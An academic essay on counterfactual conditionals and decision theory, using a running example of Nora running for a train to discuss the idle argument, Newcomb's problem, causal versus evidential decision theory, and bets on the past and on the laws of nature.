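Suppose the doors stayed open for another minute, so the if-sentence is true. Premise 1 may be false because Nora would have liked to catch the train, but not enough to arrive hot and out of breath. Premise 2 may be false because she misread the clock and thought it was too late, or because she was reading a message and had no belief about running. Premise 3 may be false because she knew what to do and wanted to do it, but stayed where she was out of weakness of will. In each case she would still have caught the train if she had run, because her desires, beliefs and resolve did not affect how long the doors stayed open.

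But Nora may also have lacked the belief in premise 2 because she saw, correctly, that the doors had locked. In that case running would have failed. To reach this conclusion just from seeing her stand still, an observer has to assume that she was both rational and right about her prospects:

1. Nora wanted to catch the train more than she wanted to avoid running.
2. If running would have got her the train, she believed that it would. (She was right about her prospects.)
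3. If she wanted the train that much and believed that running would get it, she ran. (She was rational.)
4. She did not run.
5. So she did not believe that running would get her the train. (From 1, 3 and 4.)
6. So running would not have got her the train. (From 2 and 5.)

This argument is valid, and on some mornings all its premises may be true. Its conclusion is that the if-sentence is false. On Stalnaker's theory, the even-if sentence follows, provided that running was possible, but on Lewis's theory it follows only that Nora might have missed the train if she had run. An observer who doesn't know how much she wanted the train can conclude only that running would not have been worth it. Perhaps she would have caught the train but twisted her ankle.

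The observer is treating Nora's behaviour as evidence about the doors. Edgington is inclined to think that counterfactuals matter mainly because people need them for inferences of this kind. In one of her examples, a doctor rules out a liver problem because the blood test was normal and would not have been normal if the liver had been at fault. Such inferences can go wrong. Someone who infers from dark windows that the neighbours are out will have to reconsider on learning of a power cut, as will the observer on learning that Nora was reading a message.

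He also has to be careful about what he holds fixed when he imagines Nora running. If he keeps her rational and right about her prospects, she runs only for a train she can catch. He is then backtracking, and the premises that refute the if-sentence on its ordinary reading will support it instead. For the ordinary reading, he should keep the doors locked and suppose that Nora's judgement failed this once.

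### Assuming something and supposing it counterfactually

A contradiction can prove that an assumption is false without showing anything about what would have happened if it had been true. Someone who assumes a claim for reductio wants to know whether it is true, so she can use everything else she knows. If the claim conflicts with any of that, it is false. To prove that there is no largest prime number, for example, a mathematician assumes that there is one and uses the rest of arithmetic to derive a contradiction.

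Somebody who supposes counterfactually that Nora ran already knows that she didn't. He wants to know what running would have led to, so he has to set aside the fact that she stood still, along with whatever depended on it. If he keeps that fact, he can reason as follows:

1. Assume that Nora ran.
2. Nora stood still. (This is a known fact.)
3. These contradict each other, so she did not run.

The proof is valid. But if he turns whatever follows from steps 1 and 2 into counterfactuals, he will "prove" both the if-sentence and the even-if sentence, as the argument from the past and the laws did. The contradiction shows only that he kept a fact he should have set aside, so it gives him no reason to think that running was hopeless.

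A reductio can still be useful within a counterfactual supposition if it relies only on facts that would have stayed the same. Suppose Nora had run, and assume for reductio that she would have missed the train. The stairs take ten seconds at a run, the doors stayed open for a minute, and neither fact depended on whether she ran. She would therefore have reached the doors with fifty seconds to spare and boarded, which contradicts the assumption. So if she had run, she would have caught the train.

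Indicative conditionals allow less freedom about what to set aside. In *Indicative Conditionals* (1975), Stalnaker calls the worlds compatible with what the speakers take for granted the context set. He adds the following rule to his closest-world semantics, where f(A, w) is again the closest world to w in which A is true:

**For an indicative with antecedent A: if w is in the context set, and A is true somewhere in that set, then f(A, w) is in the set too.**

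Whatever the speakers take for granted therefore carries over into the supposition of an indicative conditional. If the police have established that the murderer used an ice pick, and the butler is still a suspect, they can say, "If the butler did it, he used an ice pick." The subjunctive signals that the speaker may be suspending one of these shared assumptions. So a detective can argue that the murderer used an ice pick, that the butler would not have used one if he had done it, and that somebody else was therefore the murderer. She suspends the assumption about the ice pick when she supposes that the butler did it, and then uses it as evidence that he didn't. The argument makes no sense with "If the butler did it, he didn't use an ice pick", because she can't suspend that assumption in the indicative.

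### The idle argument

An old argument for doing nothing goes wrong by holding the outcome fixed. Cicero reports it in *De Fato* (44 BC). Ancient writers called it the idle argument because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. It concerns a sick man wondering whether to call a doctor.

1. Either it is your fate to recover or it is your fate not to recover.
2. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
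3. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that fate determines everything, replied that some outcomes are fated only together with other events. If it is Laius's fate to have a son, Oedipus, it would be wrong to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it would be wrong to add "whether or not he has an opponent". Similarly, it may be the sick man's fate both to call the doctor and to recover. Origen and Diogenianus also preserve versions of the reply, although Ferreira (2012) argues that Diogenianus's report has peculiarities that other scholars have overlooked.

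Chrysippus has good reason to reject step 2, but his examples make this look easier than it is. It is logically impossible to wrestle without an opponent, but people do sometimes recover without a doctor. Calling one matters if *this* man would not recover without treatment. That is a claim about what would happen if he didn't call, and it does not follow from the fact that fate includes both the call and the recovery. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) maintains that Alexander's later version of the argument hits its target, unlike many of his other objections to the Stoics.

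The argument can also be made without mentioning fate. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, recalls a form of it that was popular in London during the bombing. A man hears the siren and sets off for the shelter. The fatalist tells him that a bomb is either going to kill him or not. If it is, it will kill him whatever precautions he takes, so they will be ineffective. If it isn't, he will survive even if he takes none, so they are superfluous. The fatalist concludes that the man may as well stay in bed.

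Dummett lets the fatalist infer "If you take no precautions, you will survive" from "You will survive". Some uses of "if" allow this, including the material conditional. But on any such use, "If you take no precautions, you will survive" is compatible with "If you take no precautions, you will die". Both are true of a man who will take precautions and survive. Dummett counts precautions as capable of being effective when the man will survive if he takes them and will die if he doesn't. The fatalist's conditional contradicts neither condition, so it can't show that precautions are superfluous.

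Stalnaker agrees that the argument fails, but he wants to explain why it seemed convincing. He doubts that people were confusing a weak "if" with a strong one, because he doubts that English has both. His explanation instead distinguishes valid inferences from reasonable ones. An inference is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. It is *reasonable* if anyone who accepts the premises, in a context where it is appropriate to assert them, is committed to the conclusion.

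Suppose the man has accepted that a bomb will kill him but hasn't yet decided whether to go to the shelter. He can reasonably conclude that going there won't help. Similarly, if he has accepted that he will survive and is still undecided, he can reasonably conclude that he doesn't need the shelter. The fatalist's mistake is to combine these two conclusions. We may infer "C or D" from "A or B" if C follows validly from A and D follows validly from B. It isn't enough that each inference is reasonable for somebody who has accepted its premise. The man in the street has accepted only that one of the two things will happen, so he can still think that where he goes determines which one.

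Stalnaker's diagnosis seems to explain the argument's appeal better than Dummett's, because each half would be good advice to somebody in the right position. It also explains why it matters that the man has already decided. If he expects to survive *because* he is going to the shelter, he has no right to add that he would survive without it. Djordjevic (2020) has since proposed a related solution, which distinguishes arguments that preserve truth from arguments that preserve validity, and has also applied it to some puzzles about counterfactuals.

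After the train has left, a fatalist might argue that Nora missed it, that she therefore missed it whether or not she ran, and that running would have been pointless. The second step may be harmless if he means it as an indicative. But the conclusion needs the counterfactual that she would have missed the train even if she had run, and he can't simply assume this because she in fact missed it.

Dummett mainly wanted to know whether similar reasoning is any better when it is about the past. A father hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and he prays that his son did not drown. Somebody tells him that his son has either drowned or not, so the prayer is either useless or superfluous. Many people who reject the air-raid argument find this one persuasive, although it has the same form. If this argument is any good, it must therefore rely on an extra assumption,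 that what has already happened doesn't depend on what people do now. We make the same assumption about Nora. If the doors had already locked, running was pointless because it would not have unlocked them, and the fact that they had either locked or not adds nothing to this.

### From determinism to resignation

People may still make the fatalist's mistake when they hear about determinism. In some experiments, participants who read texts defending determinism became more likely to cheat or behave vindictively. This may be because most people are natural incompatibilists, so participants who came to believe in determinism stopped believing they were morally responsible.

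In *Determinism, Self-Efficacy, and the Phenomenology of Free Will*, Holton (2009) suggests a different explanation. He thinks that the effort of keeping a resolution is part of what free will feels like. Readers can easily take determinism to mean that such effort is futile, which confuses it with fatalism, much as the idle argument did. They then lose some of their self-efficacy, the belief that their efforts can succeed, and give in to temptation more easily. This explanation doesn't require them to have a theory about whether responsibility is compatible with determinism.

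Both explanations predict more cheating, so cheating alone cannot decide between them. It would help to ask participants whether they still expected their efforts to make a difference, and separately whether they thought people deserve blame. There may also be less to explain than there seemed in 2009, because several later attempts to replicate the cheating result failed. But Holton's suggestion is interesting even without that result. If Nora thinks determinism makes running futile, she will stay on the stairs and miss her train. She may then take missing it as confirmation that running was futile, although she would have caught the train if she had run.

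### Predictions that the agent knows

Resignation would be easier to defend if Nora could find out in advance what she was going to do, but determinism doesn't imply that she can. There is even an argument that such knowledge would undermine itself. Suppose a screen on the stairs shows "Nora will stay where she is". She believes it, and then runs just to prove it wrong. An agent who is free to act on her knowledge can falsify any prediction of her action by doing something else. She can also falsify "I will do whatever this calculation yields" if she can finish the calculation in time. So if she knows a function and can compute its output before she acts, it can't be a law that she does whatever the output specifies.

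Determinism, however, requires only that something fixes what Nora does, not that she knows what it is. If a psychologist seals a written prediction in an envelope and opens it after the train has left, Nora has no chance to defy it.

Suppose that Nora were a program. She could not learn her own next action in time by simulating the computer that she runs on, because the simulation would take at least as long as the original. A faster machine could run the simulation and tell her the result, but the message would then be part of her input, so the simulation would have to take it into account. If she always does the opposite of what the screen announces, her behaviour is as follows:

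- If the screen shows "Nora will run", she stays.
- If the screen shows "Nora will stay", she runs.

This is deterministic, and an engineer who knows the rule and chooses the message can predict exactly what Nora will do, but he cannot make the screen show a true prediction. The argument therefore rules out certain true announcements to certain agents, but it is not evidence against determinism.

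An agent who can falsify a prediction may have no wish to do so. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes what she calls the happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. On the way to the station, Nora may be certain that she will run if she sees the doors open. When she sees them open, she runs, for the reasons that made her certain. If we say that she could have proved her prediction wrong, we may mean only that she would have done so if she had chosen to. Her prediction rested on good evidence that she wouldn't choose to.

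It also matters how Nora knows that she will miss the train. Dummett distinguishes predictions based on causal laws from the knowledge people have of what they intend to do. If Nora knows from the timetable and the length of the stairs that she will miss the train whatever she does, she can't consistently believe that she could catch it by running. But if her only grounds for predicting that she will miss it are that she intends to stay, the prediction gives her no reason to stay. Once she decides to run, she no longer has that intention or any grounds for the prediction.

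### A game with a move that nobody will make

Players in a game often know that a move won't occur, but still need to work out what would happen if it did. Suppose Nora and the guard play a game with two moves, and Nora moves first. If she stays, the game ends and she takes the next train. If she runs, the guard sees her and chooses whether to lock the doors or hold them. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each player.

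| Outcome | Nora | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Nora stays | 1 | 2 |
| Nora runs, the guard locks the doors | 0 | 1 |
| Nora runs, the guard holds the doors | 2 | 0 |

Both players are rational, and each knows that the other is. If Nora ran, the guard would lock the doors, because he prefers 1 to 0. She knows this, so she stays. Her rationality rules out running, but her reason for staying is a counterfactual about running.

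A proof by reductio that Nora doesn't run starts by assuming that she does. Since she is rational, she runs only if she expects to get more than 1, so she must expect the guard to hold the doors. But she knows that he would lock them. This contradiction proves that she doesn't run. If she used it to work out what running would lead to, however, she could just as well conclude that the guard would hold the doors and she would get 2, and then she would have no reason to stay. To deliberate sensibly, she has to suppose that she runs, drop the assumption that she chooses rationally, and keep the assumption that the guard does.

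In the 1990s, the game theorist Robert Aumann and Stalnaker developed different accounts of what players may keep in such cases. For Aumann, a rational player would choose rationally at every point in the game, including points the players never reach. He proved in 1995 that players will follow backward induction if this kind of rationality is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows that all the players have it, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Backward induction means working out the best last move first, then the best move before it, and so on back to the start. Stalnaker pointed out that a player who sees an unexpected move may change his mind about the person who made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of how to revise beliefs in such situations have the same formal structure as closest-world theories of counterfactuals.

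In the two-move game it makes no difference what the guard would come to think of Nora, because locking the doors is better for him in any case. It does make a difference if she has a further move. Suppose that once the guard holds the doors, she can either board at once or keep the train waiting while she finishes a phone call, and that the outcomes now have these values:

| Outcome | Nora | Guard |
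|---|---|---|
| Nora stays | 2 | 2 |
| Nora runs, the guard locks the doors | 1 | 1 |
| Nora runs, the guard holds the doors, she boards | 3 | 3 |
| Nora runs, the guard holds the doors, she keeps talking | 0 | 0 |

By backward induction, Nora should run, because she would board and the guard would therefore hold the doors. But suppose she expects him to lock them. Then she does best to stay. The guard knows what she expects and is sure she will stay. If he saw her run, he might conclude that she was not rational after all and that she would probably keep talking. In that case he would lock the doors, as she expects.

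On Stalnaker's account, both players can be rational and know this about each other, because the guard would stop believing that Nora is rational only if she ran, and she doesn't. On Aumann's account, the guard is not rational, because he knows that she would board if he held the doors and he would lock them anyway. If Stalnaker is right, the even-if sentence can be true of a rational Nora although the doors are open and she has plenty of time to reach them. The guard would hold the doors for a passenger he thought was rational, but he would lock them if he saw Nora running, because he would no longer think that she was rational.

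## Which counterfactuals should guide a decision?

In her game with the guard, Nora had to work out what he would do if she ran, even though she was not going to run. Decision theories use the answers to such questions in a rule for ranking her options, the things she can do. The rule uses V(O), which is how much she values an outcome O, and Cr(X), her credence in X, which is how confident she is of X on a scale from 0 to 1.

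Evidential decision theory ranks an option A by how good the outcome is likely to be given that she takes it:

**EV(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) · V(O)**

Causal decision theory ranks options by what they would bring about. Allan Gibbard and William Harper stated it in 1978 with counterfactuals:

**U(A) = Σ Cr(A > O) · V(O)**

Σ means that we do the multiplication for every possible outcome and add the results. The formulas differ only in the credence they use. Cr(O | A) is how confident Nora is of O on the assumption that she in fact does A, while Cr(A > O) is how confident she is that O would happen if she did A.

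Suppose she values catching the train after a run at 8, missing it after a run at −2, and missing it without a run at 0. If she is 90 per cent confident that she would catch it if she ran, then U(run) = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7. Staying is worth 0, so she should run. Evidential decision theory gives the same result if she is 90 per cent confident that she will catch the train given that she runs. These two credences usually match, so the theories usually agree.

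Gibbard and Harper's formula works only if some definite outcome would result from each option. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If nothing settles how the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. Both get a credence of 0, so the formula gives the bet a value of 0 and treats accepting it as no worse than declining. The same problem arises in Nora's case if the guard might or might not hold the doors, because on Lewis's theory the if-sentence and the even-if sentence are then both false. Lewis's own version of causal decision theory avoids this by using counterfactuals about chances, such as "If Nora ran, she would have an even chance of catching the train".

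### Two boxes

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case in which the theories disagree. Suppose Nora is on a game show and has two boxes in front of her, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday an oracle predicted her choice. A machine then put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the prediction was that she would take both. Nora is 99 per cent confident that the prediction is right, whichever option she takes, and she knows that nothing she does now can affect what is in the opaque box.

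| | Opaque box has $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Nora takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Nora takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If each dollar is worth 1 to her, the evidential calculation is as follows:

- EV(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- EV(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For the causal calculation, let m be her credence that the million is in the box. The machine finished its work yesterday, so if the million is there, it would be there whichever option she took.

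- U(one box) = 1,000,000m
- U(both boxes) = 1,000,000m + 1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 better, whatever m is. Kment sets out two arguments for this answer in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. The first is that taking both boxes is the dominant option, because Nora gets more that way whatever the opaque box contains. The second is that if she could see inside the opaque box, she would take both whether she saw a million dollars or nothing, so she already knows what she would choose if she were better informed. Defenders of taking one box can answer that people who do so average $990,000, compared with $11,000 for people who take both.

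### What the prediction would have been

Suppose Nora takes both boxes and finds only $1,000. She can say, "Even if I had taken only the opaque box, I would not have got the million", because the box was empty. But a friend can say, "If you had taken only the opaque box, you would have got the million", because the oracle would probably have foreseen it. Nora holds yesterday's prediction fixed and changes only her choice. Her friend backtracks and changes the prediction too, as Beth did when she imagined a net under Smith.

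Terence Horgan defended the friend's way of reasoning in 1981. If we read the counterfactuals in Gibbard and Harper's formula as backtracking, Nora should be 99 per cent confident that she would get the million if she took one box. The formula then gives an expected value of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, the same as evidential decision theory. The formula can therefore support either choice, depending on how we interpret ">".

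In a note on Horgan in *Causal Decision Theory Is False*, Ahmed (2010) cites Lewis for the reply that a theory built on backtracking counterfactuals would not deserve to be called causal. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the theory would give bad advice. The stairs example gives a better reason for doubt. Nora's friend reasoned that if Nora had run, the doors would already have been closing. If Nora let that counterfactual guide her, she would stand still in front of doors she could see were open.

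Evidential decision theory avoids this mistake, because she already knows that the doors are open and can include this in her evidence. A defender of backtracking can likewise insist that she hold fixed whatever she can see and revise only what she can't, such as the prediction. But then her evidence alone settles what she should do, and it is hard to see what the counterfactuals add to the evidential theory.

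### Setting the choice by hand

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a third way of supposing an act, which he called an intervention. It uses causal models like those that Gallow used for the train. A model of the game show might contain four variables:

- K is Nora's character yesterday.
- F is the oracle's prediction, which depends on K.
- M is whether the million is in the box, which depends on F.
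- A is Nora's choice, which depends on K.

Learning that Nora took one box would give us evidence about her character, and therefore about the prediction and the million. To intervene on A, we delete the rule that makes her choice depend on her character and set A to "one box". We then recalculate only what depends on A. Her character, the prediction and the million don't depend on it, so their probabilities stay the same. In Pearl's notation, Cr(M | A = one box) is 0.99, but Cr(M | do(A = one box)) equals Cr(M). An agent who evaluates her options by intervening will therefore take both boxes.

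*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* uses such a graph for a customer who is considering surgery on her palm. Without surgery, the lines on her palm show whether her destiny is good or bad. Surgery costs $10 and makes the lines look good whatever her destiny is. She gets $100 if her destiny is good and $10 if it is bad, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Setting "surgery" to "yes" changes the lines but not her destiny, so her expected payoff is $45 with surgery and $55 without it.

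Lewis's small miracles and Pearl's interventions both separate an act from its causes. The difference is that Lewis describes a possible world in which the separation happens, perhaps through some neurons in Nora's brain, whereas an intervention is an operation on a model and requires no story about her neurons. For the same reason, it doesn't tell us what the world would have been like just before she acted. (Functional decision theory instead intervenes on the output of the procedure by which Nora decides, which changes the prediction too.)

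### Does the theory need causation?

Neither of the two opening formulas mentions causes. According to Gallow, Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory is importantly different from, and better than, causal decision theory "properly so-called."

Cases of pre-emption show how the two could differ. Kment describes one in which either of two buttons will improve the world, and Nora could face a similar case. She is on the platform and can press a button to open the train doors. If she doesn't, another passenger certainly will a moment later, and she will still have plenty of time to board. Pressing the button would cause the doors to open, but they would open anyway and she doesn't care who opens them, so pressing is no better than waiting. A theory on which she should cause as much good as possible would favour pressing, whereas Gibbard and Harper's formula gives both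 options the same value.

Gallow replies to Hedden that the founders of causal decision theory were counterfactual theorists. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper used Hedden's preferred formula. Lewis used counterfactuals about chances, and James Joyce wrote that evaluating an act means asking what would happen if someone performed it. Brian Skyrms is the hardest to count as a counterfactual theorist, because he wanted to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals and held fixed the factors outside the agent's influence. But he accepted a counterfactual version of his theory, given his own analysis of the conditionals. According to Gallow, these writers disagreed about how to interpret the counterfactuals and how much they leave unsettled.

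The historical texts support Gallow. But the name matters less than Hedden and Gallow's agreement that Nora should ask what would happen if she pressed the button, not how much she would cause. She may still need to appeal to causation to decide which facts to hold fixed when she asks this, and determinism makes that choice difficult.

### Betting on the distant past

Ahmed's draft describes a bet which, he argues, refutes causal decision theory. In his version a woman called Suzie accepts one of two bets by raising or lowering her hand. Let Nora accept Bet 1 by running and Bet 2 by staying where she is. Both are bets on this proposition:

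**P: The state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Nora stays.**

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (Nora runs) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (Nora stays) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Nora is certain that determinism is true. She also thinks that she is free, at least in that it makes sense for her to deliberate. Let p be her credence in P. On Lewis's theory, the distant past would have been the same whether she ran or stayed, so her credence in "If I ran, P would be true" and her credence in "If I stayed, P would be true" should both be p.

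- U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 better, whatever p is, so she should run. But she also knows the following:

1. If she runs, the past and the laws determined that she would run. P is then false, and she loses $1.
2. If she stays, the past and the laws determined that she would stay. P is then true, and she wins $1.

The theory therefore tells her to take a bet she is sure to lose when she could take one she is sure to win. Someone who offered her the same bets every morning could take a dollar from her every day. On evidential decision theory, Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1, so she should stay. Pearl's interventions don't help the causal theorist here, because running has no effect on the year 10 million BC, so P keeps its probability when we set her choice.

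The trouble comes from winning $10 and losing $10, the two outcomes in the table that can't occur if the laws hold. Ahmed shows that, in the worlds a causal theorist considers, Nora wins Bet 1 only if something breaks the laws of nature. In effect she is staking $1 on a miracle, although she is certain that none will occur.

One could object that Nora should cross out these two outcomes. That would leave only a loss of $1 and a gain of $1, and any theory would favour staying. Ahmed answers that the causal theorist isn't entitled to do this. Before she decides, Nora has some credence that P is true, and the formula uses that credence to weight winning $10 if she runs.

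Another objection is that the bet is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect oracle, where causal theorists already accept ending up with less money. But Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2, including causal theorists, who insisted that their theory must somehow recommend it. This evidence is informal, but it explains why the case has worried people who were not worried by Newcomb's problem.

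A causal theorist could also say that the case refutes only the combination of freedom and determinism. Ahmed replies with a version in which the laws involve chance. Suppose that, given these laws, Nora is 80 per cent confident that a proposition Q about the past is false if she runs, and 80 per cent confident that it is true if she stays. Running wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while staying wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Running is better whether or not Q is true, so causal theorists have to favour it. But people who run lose 20 cents on average, and people who stay gain 20 cents. This version seems less persuasive, because nobody is sure to lose. Someone who would take both boxes on the game show has the same reason to run here.

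### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's other bet appears in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), where he concludes that causal decision theory can avoid the counterexample only by a change that entails incompatibilism. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) presents the bet as a scientist's choice. The scientist, here called Nora, is almost certain that a system of deterministic laws, L, is true. She has to end her article by endorsing or denying L, and she cares only about being right.

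| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nora endorses L | 1 | 0 |
| Nora denies L | 0 | 1 |

If she is 95 per cent confident of L, she should endorse it. But on Lewis's view, if L is true, then if she had chosen differently, a miracle would have occurred and L would have been false. The next table shows whether each conclusion would have been right.

| What is actually the case | If Nora endorsed L | If Nora denied L |
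|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | Right | Right |
| L is true and she denies it | Wrong | Wrong |
| L is false | Wrong | Right |

Denying L does at least as well in every row. (The last row assumes that if L is false, it would still have been false had she chosen differently. Wolfgang Schwarz notes in a 2014 blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*, that this should hold in almost all such situations.) Suppose Nora's credence in L doesn't depend on what she writes, and let e be her credence that she will endorse it. Then U(endorse) = 0.95e and U(deny) = 0.95e + 0.05. So by the formula, she should deny L, even though she is 95 per cent sure that it is true.

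### Keeping the past, the laws or both

Dorr's counterfactuals avoid both of these results, as Kment points out. On Dorr's view, the laws would have held if Nora had run, and the ancient past would have been slightly different. So P would have been false, and she would have lost the bet. But a different bet causes trouble for him. Gallow describes two decisions that share one table of payoffs, in which X is something that Nora is certain is true:

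| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take bet a. But if X is the proposition that no miracle ever happens, Lewis's counterfactuals favour bet b. If she takes bet a, she gets $10, but if she had taken bet b, a miracle would have occurred and she would have got $11. If she takes bet b, she gets $1, but if she had taken bet a, she would have got nothing. Bet b is $1 better either way. If X is instead an exact description of the world's initial conditions, Dorr's counterfactuals favour bet b in the same way, because the initial conditions would have been different if she had chosen differently.

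Williamson and Sandgren raise the same objection to Dorr, using the example of a researcher who is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state. Gallow mentions the response that such decisions are too outlandish for our judgements about them to be reliable. Hardly anyone is nearly certain of a complete physical description of the early universe. Williamson and Sandgren answer that Newcomb's problem is also far-fetched, and causal theorists have relied on it from the start.

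Gallow's own semantics, which keeps both the laws and the initial conditions by rejecting closure, favours bet a in both decisions. This is an advantage over Lewis's and Dorr's accounts, but Gallow's semantics doesn't seem to help with Ahmed's bet on the past. The formula favoured running there because P would have stayed the same whatever Nora did, which is also true on Gallow's view.

Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to keep the laws fixed:

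- **Impossible worlds.** Following Daniel Nolan, they let the closest world in which Nora does otherwise be an impossible one. It has our past and our laws, which together determine that she endorses L, and yet she denies L. She is then wrong to deny it, as common sense requires. But we have to accept impossible worlds, and also say which of them are close. A world where she both endorses and denies L must not count as closer than one where she only denies it.
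- **The actual laws.** They suggest that scientists who debate L want to know whether *this* world obeys it. If Nora had done otherwise, L would have been false in the world where she did so, but it would still have been true that our world obeys L. On this reading, she wins by endorsing L if and only if our world obeys it.

Kment asked what happens if we stipulate that the bet is about L itself and not about what our world obeys. Williamson and Sandgren reply that, without impossible worlds, such a bet is not a genuine decision. They require that the facts about what each option would lead to not depend on which option the agent takes, but here they do. The theory then avoids giving bad advice only by giving none about a choice that looks easy.

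### Only what the facts leave open

Neither proposal is enough to handle the bet on the past, so Sandgren and Williamson add a rule, which Kment discusses. Nora should ignore an outcome of an option if she is certain that the option could have that outcome only if something broke the laws. She then ignores winning $10 by running and losing $10 by staying, so the theory favours staying.

Kment shows that a small change to the case brings the problem back. Yesterday somebody tossed a coin that had a 60 per cent chance of landing tails. If Nora runs, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she stays, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She is certain of determinism, so she knows that her chance of winning is 40 per cent if she runs (she needs heads) and 60 per cent if she stays (she needs tails). But she could win or lose with either option without a miracle, so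 the new rule doesn't exclude anything. The formula gives 0.6p + 0.4 for running and 0.6p for staying, so according to the formula she should run.

Kment thinks that causal theorists have been ignoring the wrong things. His proposal starts from the unaffected facts, which are the facts that Nora's decision does not causally influence. They normally include the past and the laws. She should evaluate each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave it possible, and ask what it would lead to given those facts. Write ◇A for "the unaffected facts are compatible with A". With Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals, the rule is:

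**U(A) = Σ Cr(A > O | ◇A) · V(O)**

In the bet on the past, the unaffected facts allow running only if P is false, so running is worth −1. They allow staying only if P is true, so staying is worth 1. The coin isn't a problem either, because the rule gives 0.4 for running and 0.6 for staying.

If Nora is certain that the unaffected facts settle what she does, ◇A is true exactly when she does A, and the rule agrees with evidential decision theory. If she is certain that they don't settle it, ◇A is true for every option, and the rule agrees with causal decision theory. If she is unsure, the rule gives a weighted average of the two theories' results.

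So whether Nora should take one box or two depends on whether she is a determinist. Kment accepts this, and gives up the unrestricted dominance argument. He also considers an objection about gradual changes of mind. Suppose Nora thinks it equally likely that the million is there or not, and that the past and the laws make one of her options 99.99 per cent likely without settling which she takes. One box is then worth 500,000 and two are worth 501,000. These values stay the same however close to 100 per cent the chance gets, but jump to 990,000 and 11,000 once she becomes certain that the past and the laws settle her choice. Kment replies that her credence in the million, given that one-boxing is possible, jumps from 0.5 to 0.99 at the same point, so we should expect her evaluation to jump too. This explains the jump, but a causal theorist can still wonder why such a small difference in physics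 should affect how many boxes she should take.

In another of Kment's cases, Nora has to endorse or deny L and has narrowed things down to three possibilities:

| Possibility | Credence | Can she endorse L? | Can she deny L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true, and it and the past determine that she denies it | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| L is true, and it and the past determine that she endorses it | 0.1 | Yes | No |
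| L is false, and her choice is open | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

"Can" here means that the unaffected facts leave the option possible. The probability that L is true, given that she can endorse it, is 0.1/0.4, or one in four, and the probability that L is false, given that she can deny it, is 0.3/0.9, or one in three. By Kment's rule she should therefore deny L, although she is 70 per cent confident that it is true. In his version of the case, she would be just as confident of L after learning which option she took. Kment finds this result plausible on reflection, because she should ignore the first possibility when she considers endorsing L. But the result is still uncomfortably close to the advice that made the bet on the laws an objection to causal decision theory.

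### A limit on every repair of this kind

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a large family of theories, which he calls suppositional theories, can't completely satisfy causal theorists. In these theories, an option's value is the average value of the ways things might turn out, weighted by how likely each is on the supposition that the agent takes the option. The family includes evidential decision theory, the standard versions of causal decision theory and Kment's rule.

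Let D be a deterministic theory that Nora thinks is more likely true than false. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she runs. She faces two problems with the same options and the same credences:

- **Betting on the laws.** By running she endorses D, and by staying she denies it. She cares only about being right. It seems that she should run.
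- **Newcomb on the past.** She gets a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus if she stays. She can't influence H, and she gets more by staying whether or not it is true. So causal theorists think that she should stay.

Write Cr_run(X) for her credence in X on the supposition that she runs, and Cr_stay(X) for her credence on the supposition that she stays. Elga's proof can be put as follows:

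1. For running to be better in the bet on the laws, Cr_run(D) must be greater than Cr_stay(not-D).
2. For staying to be better in Newcomb on the past, however large the prize and however small the bonus, Cr_run(H) must not be greater than Cr_stay(H).
3. If she runs and D is true, then H is true. So Cr_run(D) is at most Cr_run(H).
4. If she stays and H is true, then D is false. So Cr_stay(H) is at most Cr_stay(not-D).
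5. By steps 2 to 4, Cr_run(D) is at most Cr_stay(not-D), which contradicts step 1.

The proof doesn't depend on how the theory interprets "if she ran", so a new account of closeness that still yields ordinary probabilities can't avoid it. Elga adds an argument in the spirit of Toby Solomon (2019), who held that supposing Nora makes one choice or the other should not change her credence in anything causally independent of that choice. If this applies to both D and H, then her credence in D is at most her credence in H (by step 3), which is at most her credence in not-D (by step 4). Her credence in D is therefore at most one half, which contradicts her belief that D is more likely true than false.

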